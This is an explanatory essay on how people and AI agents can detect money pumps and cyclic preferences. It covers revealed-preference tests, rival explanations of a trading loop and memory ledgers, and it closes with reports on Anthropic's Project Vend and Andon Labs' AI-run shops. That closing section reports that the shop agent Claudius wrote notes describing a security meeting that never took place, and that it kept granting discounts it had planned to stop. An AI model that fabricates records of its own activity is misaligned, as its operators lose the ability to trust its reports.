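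For the groceries, the researchers set σ at 1.11 cents per unit, the standard deviation of the coupon discounts. No household's loss was large enough to reject rationality. The test rejected about 5% of the cases only when they reduced σ to a fifth of that value. But the test is lenient by design. It compares each loss with the largest loss that errors could produce in a rational shopper, not the typical loss, so a household that passes could still have inconsistent preferences.

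An agent that logs the prices it paid removes this source of error and can treat smaller losses as evidence of inconsistency. It would still need to allow for mistakes in its choices.

Echenique and colleagues also used the size of the losses to look for changes in taste. If people want ice cream more in summer, loops that combine summer and winter purchases should cost them more than loops within the colder months. But the average loss was lower for summer and winter (1.5%) than for winter and spring (2.2%). This may be because shops often cut prices when demand peaks, which could hide a seasonal change. Chen and colleagues used a different method on purchases of meat and vegetables in China, and did find that tastes in spring differed from those in autumn and winter.

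### Reordering all the purchases

An agent can't work out its total loss from an average across loops. If the rice and beans shopper repeated the same two purchases the following week, the money pump index would still be 20%, though the total loss would have doubled.

Lanier and colleagues measure the total. They imagine a trader who sells the shopper every bundle on the day the shopper wants it, but buys the same bundles in a cheaper order. The total money pump is the most the trader could earn this way:

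TMP = max Σ pₜ·(xₜ − xᵣ₍ₜ₎),

where r(t) is the purchase whose bundle the trader buys on occasion t, and the maximum is over all possible orders. In the earlier record of three purchases at $22 each, the trader could buy each bundle on the day it cost $13. The shopper spent $66, the trader would have spent $39, and the total money pump is $27. For a long record, there is no need to try every order, because a linear programme finds the answer. The task is mathematically the same as matching bakeries to cafés so that the total cost of deliveries is as low as possible.

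This measure can detect losses in records that satisfy GARP. Suppose a shopper buys 3 units of a single good on one day, when the price is $2, and 1 unit the next day, when the price is $1. The shopper spends $7. Buying 1 unit on the first day and 3 on the second would have provided the same 4 units for $5, so the total money pump is $2. The record still satisfies GARP because the purchases don't form a loop. On the first day, the shopper could have bought 1 unit and chose 3, which gives an arrow from 3 units to 1. On the second day, 3 units would have cost more than the shopper spent, so there is no arrow back.

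The shopper bought the two extra units for $4 on the first day, showing that they were worth at least $4, but didn't buy them for $2 on the second day, showing that they were worth at most $2. These judgements conflict only if a dollar was worth the same on both days. Afriat's inequalities from the earlier test require 4λ₁ ≤ u₁ − u₂ ≤ 2λ₂, where u₁ and u₂ are the utilities of the two purchases and λ₁ and λ₂ are the values of an extra dollar on each day. An extra dollar must therefore have been worth at least twice as much on the second day. That could easily be true if the first day was payday and the shopper had only a dollar left by the second. GARP allows for this explanation, but the total money pump counts the whole $2 as a loss.

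The measures give these results for the examples so far:

| Record | Spent | Efficiency index | Money pump index | Total money pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice and beans | $10 | 0.80 | 20% | $2 |
| Three purchases at $22 | $66 | 0.59 | 41% | $27 |
| Purchases of 10¢, 10¢ and $1 (loop of all three) | $1.20 | 1.00 | 82.5% | 99¢ |
| One good | $7 | 1.00 | no loop | $2 |

An agent has to decide which assumption fits its circumstances. Echenique and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume a constant value of money for supermarket shopping, where each purchase is a small part of a household's budget. The assumption is less reasonable for someone who runs out of money before the end of the month, or for large purchases such as a car.

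### What the total measures

Lanier and colleagues prove that the total money pump equals two other quantities, each describing a way that choices can fall short of a utility function. They consider every utility function that is continuous, rises with the amount of each good, and is concave (has no increasing returns).

- *Least overspending.* Take a utility function and add up the utility of all the purchases in the record. Find the cheapest way to get the same total at the prices the shopper faced. The difference between that cost and what the shopper spent is the overspending, and the total money pump is its smallest value under any well-behaved function.
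- *Least wasted utility.* Measure utility in dollars and subtract what each purchase cost. This is called quasilinear utility. On each occasion, compare the result with the best the shopper could have done. The total money pump is also the smallest possible sum of these shortfalls.

In the one-good example, suppose the two extra units were worth $3 to the shopper. The shopper lost $1 on the first day by paying $4 for them, and another $1 on the second day by not buying them for $2. If the units were worth $3.50, the shopper lost 50 cents on the first day and $1.50 on the second. Any value between $2 and $4 gives a total loss of at least $2, and values outside that range give more.

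The general proof starts with a lower bound on the waste. Whatever the utility function, the waste on each day is at least the gap between the shopper's purchase and the bundle the trader bought that day. The utilities cancel when these gaps are added up, because the shopper and the trader bought the same bundles in different orders. Only the difference in cost remains, so the waste can't be smaller than the trader's profit. The waste can also equal that profit. Once the trader has found the cheapest order, no further reordering would save money, so some well-behaved utility function makes each of the trader's purchases the best available that day. Under this function, the shopper's waste equals the trader's profit.

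The result gives an agent the minimum amount of money it wasted. It might have wasted far more under its true utility function, but it couldn't tell this from the record of purchases alone.

A shopper can avoid this loss without knowing on the first day that the price will fall. With one good, the total money pump is zero as long as the shopper never buys more at a higher price than at a lower one. They can do this by deciding what each extra unit is worth to them and sticking to those values. The trader doesn't need much foresight either. Lanier and colleagues show that if prices and purchases follow a stable random pattern, a trader who knows only how often each price and each bundle comes up can eventually earn as much per purchase as one who can predict everything.

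They also suggest that acting on outdated prices could be the cause, since this wastes money even when a shopper has a good utility function. For example, if the one-good shopper had mixed up the two days' prices, they would have bought 3 units believing the price was $1 and 1 unit believing it was $2. An agent could test for this by checking whether its purchases fit last week's prices better than this week's.

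### Consistency in different domains

An agent could save a lot of work by checking its purchases in one area and assuming that it was about as consistent everywhere else. Chen and colleagues tested whether this assumption holds for people. They had two years of records from a supermarket chain in southern China and recruited 1,055 of its regular customers for an experiment. Each customer made 22 decisions about how to divide 100 tokens between two accounts, which converted tokens to cash at different rates. A random draw decided which account paid out.

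On average, people were about equally consistent in both settings, with an efficiency index of 0.94 in the experiment and 0.95 for their purchases of meat and vegetables. But a person's score in one setting did not predict their score in the other. The correlation was −0.01 for both the efficiency index and the money pump index, and two other measures gave similar results.

The researchers then gave 302 other customers three tasks with the same kind of screen, and found more agreement:

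| Comparison | Correlation of efficiency indices |
|---|---|
| Experiment and supermarket | −0.01 |
| Risky choices and sharing money with a stranger | 0.41 |
| Risky choices and choosing food, both in the experiment | 0.31 |
| Sharing money and choosing food, both in the experiment | 0.25 |
| Different types of food in the supermarket | −0.05 to 0.17 |
| Different years in the supermarket | 0.11 to 0.19 |

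Part of the explanation could be that supermarket scores are noisy. If someone's score in one pair of years barely predicts their score in another, it can hardly predict their behaviour in an experiment. Chen and colleagues had to reconstruct each shopper's budget from what they bought, and suggest that errors in doing so may have weakened the correlation. They also tested whether each person's choices were more consistent than the same spending patterns shuffled among that person's budgets. About 77% of people passed in the experiment, but only 23% in the supermarket. When the researchers made stronger assumptions about people's preferences, the correlations within the supermarket rose considerably, but the one between the supermarket and the experiment stayed close to zero.

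Consistency may also depend on different skills in the supermarket and in the experiment. Customers who shopped more often were more consistent in the supermarket but not in the experiment. Those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were better at avoiding plainly inferior options in the experiment, but were no more consistent in the supermarket. People also became more consistent during the experiment, with the average efficiency index rising from 0.967 in the first half to 0.981 in the second.

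These results come from people. An artificial agent that used one procedure for all its choices might be equally consistent in every domain, but it would have to test itself in several domains to establish that. A person whose investments show no sign of a money pump has little reason to assume the same of their grocery shopping, and the low correlations between years suggest that they should test their grocery purchases more than once.

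## Deciding between rival explanations of one record

Suppose the job candidate goes round the dean's loop four times. The record then contains twelve accepted trades: C over A, B over C and A over B, four times each. The candidate has paid $240 to end up with contract A again. A cycle in the candidate's preferences would explain this, but so might errors, changing tastes or a liking for swapping. The candidate can compare these explanations by working out how probable each one makes the twelve trades.

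### Twelve trades

The table assumes that the candidate departs from their own preference or rule 10% of the time, except when tossing a coin.

| Explanation | Errors needed | Probability of this record |
|---|---|---|
| The cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A | 0 | 0.9¹², or 28% |
| The ranking A, B, C | 4 | 0.9⁸ × 0.1⁴, or 0.004% |
| A coin toss at every offer | – | 0.5¹², or 0.02% |
| A liking for swapping | 0 | 0.9¹², or 28% |

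Every ordinary ranking conflicts with at least one trade in each lap, so a candidate with such a ranking must have made at least four errors. Each of those four trades is nine times as likely if the candidate has the cycle (0.9 compared with 0.1). The whole record is therefore 9⁴, or 6,561, times as likely under the cycle as under the best ordinary ranking. The record is also more likely if the candidate chose by coin toss than if it had that ranking.

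The cycle keeps a large advantage at other error rates. The ranking fits best if the candidate errs a third of the time, and even then the cycle with a 10% error rate fits nearly 600 times better. The advantage depends much more on whether the errors are independent. If the candidate only copied their first-lap answers on later laps, it falls to nine to one.

Changing tastes can explain all twelve trades, but only if the candidate's ranking changed at least five times. Five changes could be placed in the eleven gaps between trades in 462 ways. The candidate could start with any of six rankings, and each change could lead to any of the other five. That makes 462 × 6 × 5⁵, or about 8.7 million, possible histories, and only one of them matches every trade. If all the histories were equally likely and the candidate made no errors, the record would have a probability of about 1 in 8.7 million,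 compared with 1 in 4,096 if the candidate had tossed a coin for each trade. Changes with a common cause, such as lunches at which the dean persuaded the candidate, are more believable.

### A liking for swapping

A money-pump record alone can't show whether an agent has cyclic preferences or a taste for novelty. If the agent simply likes swapping whatever it holds, that explains all twelve trades exactly as well as a cycle does. More rounds of the same offers wouldn't help, because the agent would accept every offer under either explanation.

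The rival explanations differ in what the candidate cares about. Gustafsson defines a final outcome as a description of the world that includes everything the agent cares about, so for someone who enjoys swapping, the outcome has to include the swaps. A contributor to *A confusion about preference orderings*, a LessWrong forum discussion, observes that the money-pump argument seems to treat preferences as being about states of the world at a single time. A liking for novelty isn't a preference of that kind, because it depends on what the agent had before.

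### Offering the trades in reverse

Reversing the offers, as in the test for a liking for variety, separates these two explanations. If offered B for A, C for B and A for C at $20 each, a candidate with the cycle would refuse all three, and one who likes swapping would accept all three. At a 10% error rate, one refusal is nine times as likely from the first candidate as from the second, and three refusals are 729 times as likely.

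The dean can't run these offers as one continuous sequence, because a candidate with the cycle would refuse B and still be holding A. The dean would have to hand over contract B before offering C for it, and contract C before offering A. He should not repeat the persuasive lunches, because they may be why the candidate accepts the reverse trades.

An offer in each direction can have four results. For contracts A and C, they are:

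| Swaps A for C | Swaps C for A | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Prefers C |
| No | Yes | Prefers A |
| Yes | Yes | Likes swapping, or changed their mind in between |
| No | No | Attached to what they hold, or close to indifferent |

People often refuse to swap two items in either direction. In *The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves*, Knetsch (1989) gave 76 students a coffee mug each and then offered to exchange it for a chocolate bar, and 89% kept the mug. He made the opposite offer to 87 other students, and 90% kept the chocolate. Of 55 students who simply chose between the two, 56% took the mug. Each student faced only one situation, but if the groups were alike, at least 79% of students would have refused the swap whichever item they started with.

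A refusal in the reverse test could come from attachment to the current contract, but that is unlikely for this candidate, who has already given up a contract twelve times. An agent with a shorter record could choose between the two contracts in each pair while holding neither, as Knetsch's third group did. This would remove both attachment and the pleasure of swapping as explanations, since the agent would have nothing to swap.

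Practice at trading may change the result. Engelmann and Hollard (2010) cite John List's finding that the most experienced dealers in a well-functioning market showed no such reluctance to trade. They suggest that the reluctance comes mainly from uncertainty about trading, and less from not knowing which item one wants. So an agent that repeats the test many times may become more willing to trade, even if its preferences between the items stay the same.

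### Other tests an agent can run on itself

The dean always made his offers in the same order, so something that varied with the order could explain the loop. Suppose each lap took a day, with C for A in the morning and the other two offers in the afternoon. If the candidate thinks mostly about salary in the morning and about rank in the afternoon, they would rank the contracts C, B, A at the day's first offer and A, B, C at the other two. This explains all twelve trades as well. Three tests, all held in the afternoon, would distinguish it from the other explanations:

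| Explanation | Offers in reverse | C for A | Choosing between pairs, holding nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle | Refuses all three | Accepts | Choices form a loop |
| Liking for swapping | Accepts all three | Accepts | Choices fit a ranking |
| Salary in the morning, rank in the afternoon | Accepts only A for C | Refuses | Choices fit A, B, C |

Fixing the context this way works only if the candidate has guessed which circumstances matter. They can account for circumstances they haven't thought of by randomising the order and timing of the offers. Someone whose ranking depends on the time of day would then choose differently between the same two contracts on different occasions, while someone with a stable cycle would mostly repeat the same choice.

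Repeating a choice reveals the error rate, but the repetition can also change what the agent is choosing. In an experiment reported in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2015), people chose between lotteries and were paid for one randomly selected round. When the same question came up three times, separated by others, 90% of people varied their answers. When it came up three times in a row, and the researchers had told them it would, 71% still did. Most of this second group said they had varied their answers deliberately, typically to hedge or diversify. In addition, 29% of people paid a small fee at least once to let a simulated coin decide.

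Someone who varies their answers when asked the same question three times in a row may be doing so on purpose, much as they might divide a bet between two lotteries. None of those answers is an error, but an agent that calculated an error rate from the reversals would count some. Agranov and Ortoleva found that people did this almost only when neither lottery was clearly better. Those are also the choices an agent is most likely to want to check by asking itself again. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that their data could also fit tastes that change between consecutive answers. Adeney's *Motivating Mixtures* reports a later experiment in which randomness in choice explained most mixed choices and a preference for mixing explained few.

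An agent can reduce the problem by spacing out the repetitions and mixing them with other decisions. But it can't easily surprise itself, and once it has read its log it knows which answers would look consistent. It could let a program or a friend pick the questions and their timing. Before it starts, it should also write down what each explanation predicts, so that it can't adjust the explanations to fit the results.

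### Weighing fit against complexity

An explanation with enough contexts fits any record. With ten options there are 1,023 possible menus, and Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, prove that nine rankings are enough to account for any set of choices from them, one per menu. The rankings can be built around an option that the agent doesn't choose from the full menu, say the tenth. Each ranking puts a different one of the other nine options first and the tenth second. If the agent chooses one of the nine from a menu, the ranking with that option first explains the choice. If it chooses the tenth, at least one other option is missing from the menu, and the ranking with that missing option first explains the choice.

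Kalai and colleagues treat an explanation as less meaningful the more rankings it needs. They prove that as the number of options grows, almost all possible patterns of choice need the maximum, which is one fewer than the number of options. If an agent can explain its record with far fewer rankings, its choices have a regularity that most patterns lack. Demuynck (2010), in *The computational complexity of boundedly rational choice behavior*, proved that deciding whether a given number of rankings is enough is NP-complete when that number is two or more. Finding the minimum can therefore become impractical on a long record, as can finding the fewest deletions.

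The number of rankings can also be a misleading measure of complexity. Always ordering the second-cheapest wine is a simple rule, but with 100 wines it takes seven rankings to explain the choices from every possible list. A taste for novelty is also simple but looks complicated when described with rankings. Kalai and colleagues accept that an explanation's appeal depends partly on how simply one can describe when each ranking applies.

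A more practical check is for the candidate to fit each explanation to the first two laps and use it to predict the next six trades. The cycle and the liking for swapping each predict all six, and the best ordinary ranking predicts four. An explanation that adds a change of taste whenever it fails can't predict the next trade, because the change is added only after the candidate has made the trade.

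Simplicity can't settle every question about preferences, even with a perfect record. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an AI system that tries to infer a person's preferences from their behaviour. They model the person as a reward function, which scores actions by how much the person wants them, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because the planner could produce that behaviour whatever the reward function is.

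Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest combination of preferences and way of choosing does not reliably identify what a person wants. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the combination. Some of the simplest combinations are useless, such as one in which the person wants nothing and just behaves that way, or one in which their only goal is to take exactly the actions they take. Any sensible combination also has an opposite of about the same complexity, in which the person wants the reverse and always does what they want least.

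The job candidate's record has an opposite explanation of this kind, in which the candidate has the reverse cycle of preferences and always chooses the contract they like less. Such a candidate would make the same twelve trades and refuse the same three reverse offers. To rule this out, the candidate has to assume that they usually choose what they prefer. That is reasonable, but it is what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, which observations of behaviour alone can't establish.

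### Which preference is the mistake?

If the tests point to a cycle, the candidate still has to decide which of the three preferences to give up. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, propose a way to find the ranking closest to an inconsistent set of choices. For each choice, one counts the options on the menu that a proposed ranking places above the one the agent took. These are the options that would have to swap places with the chosen one for the choice to fit. The *swaps index* is the lowest average count that any ranking can achieve:

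I = min over rankings P of Σ f(M, a) × (number of options in M that P ranks above a),

where f(M, a) is the share of the record in which the agent faced menu M and took option a.

Counting swaps takes account of how bad each choice was, unlike counting deletions. If a diner who ranks four dishes once takes the worst, that choice adds three swaps, while taking the second-best adds one. Deleting a single choice would repair the record in either case. Apesteguia and Ballester illustrate the difference with an experiment in which 128 children and students each chose from 11 menus. One participant's record needed only two deletions to become consistent, but five swaps, because the deleted choices were poor. Another participant's record needed three deletions but only three swaps.

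They also prove when the method finds the agent's true ranking. For every two options, the agent must choose the better one at least as often as the worse one, counting all the menus that contain both, and strictly more often if it ever faced that pair alone. If this condition holds and every menu appears in the record, only the true ranking has the lowest count. Many models of error meet the condition, including those in which the agent occasionally picks at random. An agent that often overlooks good options may not meet it. Lu (2023) extends the result to purchases and finds that it holds for some models of error but not others.

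An agent with a real cycle has no true ranking to recover, but the method still returns an answer. For the twelve trades, it returns three:

| Ranking | Choice it contradicts | Swaps in twelve trades |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | C over A | 4 |
| B, C, A | A over B | 4 |
| C, A, B | B over C | 4 |

The other three rankings each need eight swaps. The index is therefore 4/12, or a third, and three rankings achieve it. More complete laps can't break the tie, because each lap adds one swap to the total for each of these three rankings. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that exact ties almost never occur if the frequencies of different choices can take any value, but a money pump produces equal frequencies by design.

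The tie does break if the dean stops partway through a cycle. After two further trades, C over A and B over C, the ranking B, C, A needs four swaps and the other two rankings need five. The candidate would then conclude that preferring A to B was the mistake, only because the dean stopped before offering A again. An agent shouldn't let a trader's choice of offers decide which of its preferences is wrong.

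New evidence might provide a better reason. If the candidate chose B when all three contracts were available, the ranking B, C, A would again have the fewest swaps. The candidate could also weight each preference by the most they would pay to act on it. Apesteguia and Ballester describe a version of the index with a separate weight for each pair. If the candidate would pay up to $300 to swap A for C, $200 to swap C for B and $50 to swap B for A, the weighted index would favour giving up the preference for A over B, because it has the smallest weight.

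The candidate might instead stop the losses without deciding which preference is wrong. A commenter in *Circular preferences don't lead to getting money pumped*, another LessWrong discussion, suggests that an agent that knows about its cycle could impose an internal tax on trades among the affected options. With a tax of $40, the candidate would refuse to pay the dean $20 for A, because the total of $60 is more than the $50 the swap is worth to them, and the loop would stop.

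All of these methods rely on the judgement of the agent whose consistency is in doubt. Suppose the candidate compares the three tied rankings by the contract each would lead them to choose. Ranking ABC leads to contract A, BCA to B, and CAB to C. Since the candidate prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, their preferences among the rankings also form a cycle.

The candidate needs a reason that doesn't come from those preferences. They might notice that they gave up $500 for a higher rank in two of the comparisons but wouldn't give up $1,000 for the two steps together. If each step is worth more than $500, and the values can be added, the two together are worth more than $1,000, and preferring C to A was the mistake. But the candidate could instead decide that they had given salary too little attention when the difference was only $500, in which case at least one of the other two preferences was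 wrong.

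## The memory that detection needs

By the time the dean made his third offer, the job candidate had already paid him twice. Remembering those payments might have been enough to stop the pump. Frederic Schick argued in 1986 that someone who sees "which way the wind is blowing" may well reject the next offer. Rabinowicz quotes the passage in *Money Pump with Foresight*.

Rabinowicz and Gustafsson both take Schick to mean foresight. Piper (2014), in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, takes him to mean that the agent looks back at its earlier choices, notices that they are inconsistent and stops. An agent that hasn't been told what to expect needs to look both back and ahead, because its past trades are its best evidence about future offers.

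Piper adds that noticing the pattern is enough only if it leads to a resolution the agent keeps. She therefore thinks Schick's solution depends on resolute choice, a theory the philosopher Edward McClennen developed in 1990. A resolute agent makes a plan and follows it even if it would otherwise prefer to do something else when the time comes. In Piper's view, an agent that can't remember its past and plan accordingly isn't capable of rational choice at all.

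She also argues that a single choice can never be cyclic. If the dean puts all three contracts on his desk and the candidate picks one, that only shows which one they like best. This argument assumes that choices are the only evidence of preferences. A candidate who can ask themselves how they rank each pair might find the cycle in one sitting. But an agent whose only evidence is its choices must remember some of them to find a cycle.

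### Remembering and choosing

Gustafsson's money pumps rely on Decision-Tree Separability, a principle that seems to leave no role for memory. A decision tree is a diagram of the choices an agent may face and where each one leads. Under this principle, whether an option is rational depends only on the parts of the tree that the agent can still reach. At the dean's third offer, the candidate can no longer keep A for free, so their earlier chance to do so shouldn't affect their choice.

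Resolute choice conflicts with this principle. In the Upfront Money Pump, a resolute agent could plan to refuse A⁻, then B, then C, and stick to the plan, keeping A without paying. Gustafsson objects that at the last offer the agent prefers C to A. The plan was worth adopting because the agent would otherwise have paid for A. By the last offer that can no longer happen, and the plan only keeps the agent from getting C.

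Gustafsson also rejects the idea that adopting a plan makes it impossible to break, since people often break their plans. If an agent could bind itself, doing so would be an extra option at the start, and the agent might have to give up too much to take it. An agent might instead care about keeping to its plans, but Gustafsson thinks that having decided to do something is not in itself a reason to do it.

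Rabinowicz agrees that nobody can exploit a resolute agent in this way, but he doesn't think rationality requires resolve. He suggests that rationality applies to each action separately and not to a whole series. Piper disagrees, since she thinks rational choice involves acting on what one remembers and has planned.

An agent can look for a cycle in its record without settling this dispute. Separability limits how the past may affect a choice, but the agent can still remember the past and learn from it. Suppose the dean offers contract C again. The candidate remembers that offers of B and then A followed last time, and expects them to follow again. Reasoning backwards, they pay $20 for C and refuse B. They have stopped the pump by using their memory only to predict the future, which separability allows.

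This won't work against Rabinowicz's persistent dealer, who can money-pump even an agent with foresight by repeating every refused offer. The record would still give the candidate a reason to change a preference or adopt a rule.

### The smallest useful ledger

To notice the loss, the candidate needs to remember only one number for each contract, which is their balance when they last held it. Whenever they get a contract, they look it up in this ledger. If they held it before with more money, they flag it. They then write down the new balance. Suppose the candidate starts with $100:

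| Contract obtained | Balance | Earlier entry for that contract | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (at the start) | $100 | none | write A 100 |
| C | $80 | none | write C 80 |
| B | $60 | none | write B 60 |
| A | $40 | A 100 | flag A, $60 lower |

The ledger never needs more than three lines, however many trades the candidate makes. The candidate can also detect the loss as soon as the loop closes. If they carry on, they will flag C at $20 and B at $0 as well. Until they overwrite the first entry for A, they can also recover the order of the trades. Each trade cost money, so sorting the entries from highest balance to lowest gives A, C, B and then A again, and the candidate can search that sequence for a cycle as they would any other record.

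A smaller memory may be enough, depending on what the candidate keeps. If they remember only the contract they started with, they will catch this loop but miss one that doesn't include the starting contract. If they remember only the last two contracts they held, they will never catch a loop of three. By the time they get A back, they have dropped it from memory to make room for B, and they likewise drop every later contract before it comes back.

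A single entry can work better than two. Suppose the candidate replaces it after the first, second, fourth and eighth trades, and so on, doubling the interval each time. They write down contract C after the fourth trade and get it back at the seventh, so they notice the loop after paying $140, provided they have that much to lose. Programmers use a similar method to find loops in long sequences without storing every step.

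The three-line ledger also catches the Upfront Money Pump, which involves only one trade. An agent that starts with A and $100 and trades to A and $99 would compare the two and flag the loss immediately. But a single loss can be very large. Gustafsson describes a version, the Ruinous Upfront Money Pump, in which an agent with cyclic preferences pays over $1 million for something it could have kept for free.

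The agent can protect itself by checking the ledger before it accepts an offer. At the dean's third offer, the candidate would see that accepting would leave them with A and $40, when they once had A and $100. They would still prefer that to keeping B and $60, so separability implies they should accept. If they refuse, they are acting on a rule or a changed preference. Either way, they have found the loop before making the last payment.

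### What the ledger misses

Income from elsewhere can hide a trading loss. If the candidate earns $500 between the second and third trades, they will end up with A and $540 and see no reason to flag a loss. They can avoid this by recording a running total of what they pay and receive in trades, instead of their bank balance.

The ledger also depends on the candidate recognising an item when it comes back. If the dean changes the start date on contract A before each offer, the candidate may record it as a new contract every time, even if they wouldn't pay anything to have the old date back.

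Even a correct flag doesn't explain the loss. A candidate who spent a year in each job would have the same three entries as one who made every trade in an afternoon. The owner who sold a piano and later bought it back would flag a loss too, although their tastes had changed in between. To find the cause, an agent needs a fuller record going back at least to the last time it held the flagged item:

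| What to store | What it helps to test |
|---|---|
| The full menu | Whether the item was the same each time, and what else the agent could have chosen |
| Refused offers | Whether the agent accepts almost any swap |
| Times | Whether its tastes changed, and how long it used each item |
| Context | Whether its ranking depends on the circumstances |
| The other party | Whether someone who profited from the trades also influenced them |

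The agent can also learn about the dealer from its refusals, which a list of completed trades would leave out. If the same offer returns after every refusal, the dealer may be the kind of persistent exploiter that Rabinowicz describes.

The full record grows with every choice, while the ledger grows only with the number of different items. An agent with little storage could therefore keep the ledger permanently and delete the details of each choice after a few months. It would still notice a loop that took a year to complete, but might not be able to explain it.

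### Episodes and copies

An AI agent built on a language model can use only the text in its context window, the limited amount of information the model can process at once. When an episode (a single run of the agent) ends, the agent loses any of this text that hasn't been stored for the next one.

Suppose such an agent makes one of the candidate's trades in each of three episodes. It swaps A for C in the first, C for B in the second, and B for A in the third. Each trade fits an ordinary ranking on its own, but together they form a loop. The agent can find that loop only if it reads and writes the same ledger in all three episodes.

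Copies of an agent that run at the same time have a similar problem. Suppose three copies hold contracts A, C and B, and each pays the dean $20 to swap its contract for one it prefers. The first swaps A for C, the second C for B, and the third B for A. Together they still have one of each contract, but $60 less. Only a combined ledger would show that they paid for nothing, because no single copy gets back a contract it gave up.

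The copies paid the dean $60 to broker an exchange of contracts that they could have made among themselves for free. If each copy cares only about its own contract, all three got what they wanted at a price they accepted. But if they all work for one owner who cares about the total, the owner has lost $60.

The shared ledger is evidence of cyclic preferences only if the copies all have the same preferences, since three people with different ordinary rankings could have made the same trades. Shared preferences are plausible for copies of one program with the same instructions, but they aren't guaranteed. The copies will also miss each other's trades if all three read the ledger before any of them writes to it. They can avoid this by writing down each trade before they make it.

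Philosophers have discussed a similar problem for a single agent at different times. Brian Hedden defended agents that fall for money pumps by comparing their successive selves to the players in a prisoner's dilemma, who each choose rationally but end up worse off than if both had cooperated. Gustafsson replies that those players have different preferences, while the agent in a money pump has the same preferences throughout. Its later selves also know what the earlier ones chose, so they should have no trouble coordinating. But an AI agent that starts each episode without a record of the last lacks this knowledge, and copies that run in parallel don't act in sequence.

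### When memory is unreliable

Agents often save space by replacing an old episode with a summary. After the second trade, an agent might write, "Changed contracts twice. Now associate professor, $60 left." This is accurate and probably enough for its next ordinary task, but it omits that the agent once held A with $100, which is the one fact it needs to recognise the loop at the third trade. The record "A 100, C 80, B 60" would be shorter and more useful for this purpose.

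An agent that stores everything may still fail to find the right entry. If each search succeeds 70% of the time, the agent has a 70% chance of noticing the loop at the third trade. If it misses, it gets another try with C at the fourth trade and with B at the fifth, so its chance of noticing by the time its $100 runs out is about 97%. This assumes that the failures are independent. If the agent filed the first entry under "full professorship" and always searches for "contract A", it will miss the entry every time.

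Other people may also be able to change the record. If the dean can edit the ledger, he can hide the candidate's loss by changing "A 100" to "A 40". He doesn't need access to the ledger if the agent writes down whatever he tells it. A bank statement would expose a false balance, but not a false claim about which contract the agent held. To detect that, the agent needs copies of the contracts or a log that nobody can alter afterwards.

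Three deans could each make one of the trades, months apart and without knowing about one another, each selling the candidate something the candidate wanted. The candidate would still lose the $60, even if they never dealt with the same person twice. Keeping a separate file on each dean would not help, because no single file would contain the whole loop. The ledger works here because it is organised by item, but the candidate has to keep it until the loop is complete.

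### Project Vend

*Project Vend* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a first trial, lasting about a month, in which Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs let a language model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, went by the name Claudius. It chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack. The shop's full history would have been too long for the model's context window, so the model had tools for keeping notes on things like the shop's balance and expected cash flow.

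One episode looks like a failure to learn from the past. An employee asked Claudius why it offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees when they made up "99%" of its customers. Claudius agreed that this was an excellent point. After more discussion, it announced a plan to get rid of discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Claudius only switched back and forth between two policies, so this isn't a preference cycle. It may have switched because it forgot its plan, or it may have remembered the plan and given in to the next customer who asked. Anthropic says that learning and memory were "substantial challenges" in the trial, but it also suspects that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. A log of which notes Claudius read before each discount would help to show which happened.

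The shop's largest loss came from buying metal cubes and selling them for less than they cost. The simple ledger could catch this kind of loss if it treated an empty shelf as an item. For example, suppose a shop has an empty shelf and $100, buys a cube for $60 and sells it for $45. The shop again has an empty shelf but only $85, so the ledger would flag the loss. But Claudius lost money because it quoted prices without doing any research, which is an error and not a sign of cyclic preferences.

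Claudius's notes weren't always true either. On April 1, 2025, it told customers that it would deliver products in person. After employees questioned this, its notes described a meeting with Anthropic's security team that had never taken place. An agent that writes its own ledger can corrupt it even if no dealer interferes, so it is safer to take the entries from payment and stock systems where possible.

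Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) describes a more successful phase. Claudius now ran on newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. It had a database of customers and orders, and it could always see what it had paid for its stock. The business now rarely had a week in which it lost money.

Anthropic thinks one of the most effective changes was making Claudius follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before making a customer an offer. It describes procedures as a kind of "institutional memory". An agent that follows a good procedure can avoid repeating a mistake without remembering that it made it. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from better memory, because the models, tools and instructions all changed, and customers had begun to tire of asking for discounts.

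Claudius also got a manager, another AI agent called Seymour Cash. After that, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But Seymour tripled the number of refunds and doubled that of store credits. It also approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. A record of discounts alone would have shown a great improvement, so an agent that wants to know whether it is still losing money has to record its whole balance and count store credits as debts.

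A manager like this is also a weak check on another agent's consistency. Seymour ran on the same underlying model as Claudius, and Anthropic says the two shared many blind spots. Claudius also remained easy to mislead. When staff were voting on the manager's name, one employee claimed that their entire part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg", and Claudius accepted this without evidence.

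### Newer trials

Andon Labs has since moved on to larger businesses. *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (Retail Customer Experience, 2026) describes a shop run by an AI agent. Another agent runs a café in Stockholm with human staff. *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (Associated Press, in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026) reports that the café's agent ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves. It orders far too much bread on some days and misses the bakeries' deadlines on others.

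Andon Labs thinks the agent's limited context window is the likely cause. Once its old orders leave the window, the agent "completely forgets" them. A stock ledger kept outside the window would address this, as long as the agent checked it before each order.

But this explanation doesn't fit all of the café's strange purchases. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes an account by Andon Labs in which the agent bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches because the fresh tomatoes kept spoiling. It also ordered 120 eggs, although the café has no stove. These look like failures of judgement, which an agent with a perfect memory could also have made the first time. The baristas now display the odd purchases on a shelf they call the "Hall of Shame", which records the agent's mistakes independently of its memory.

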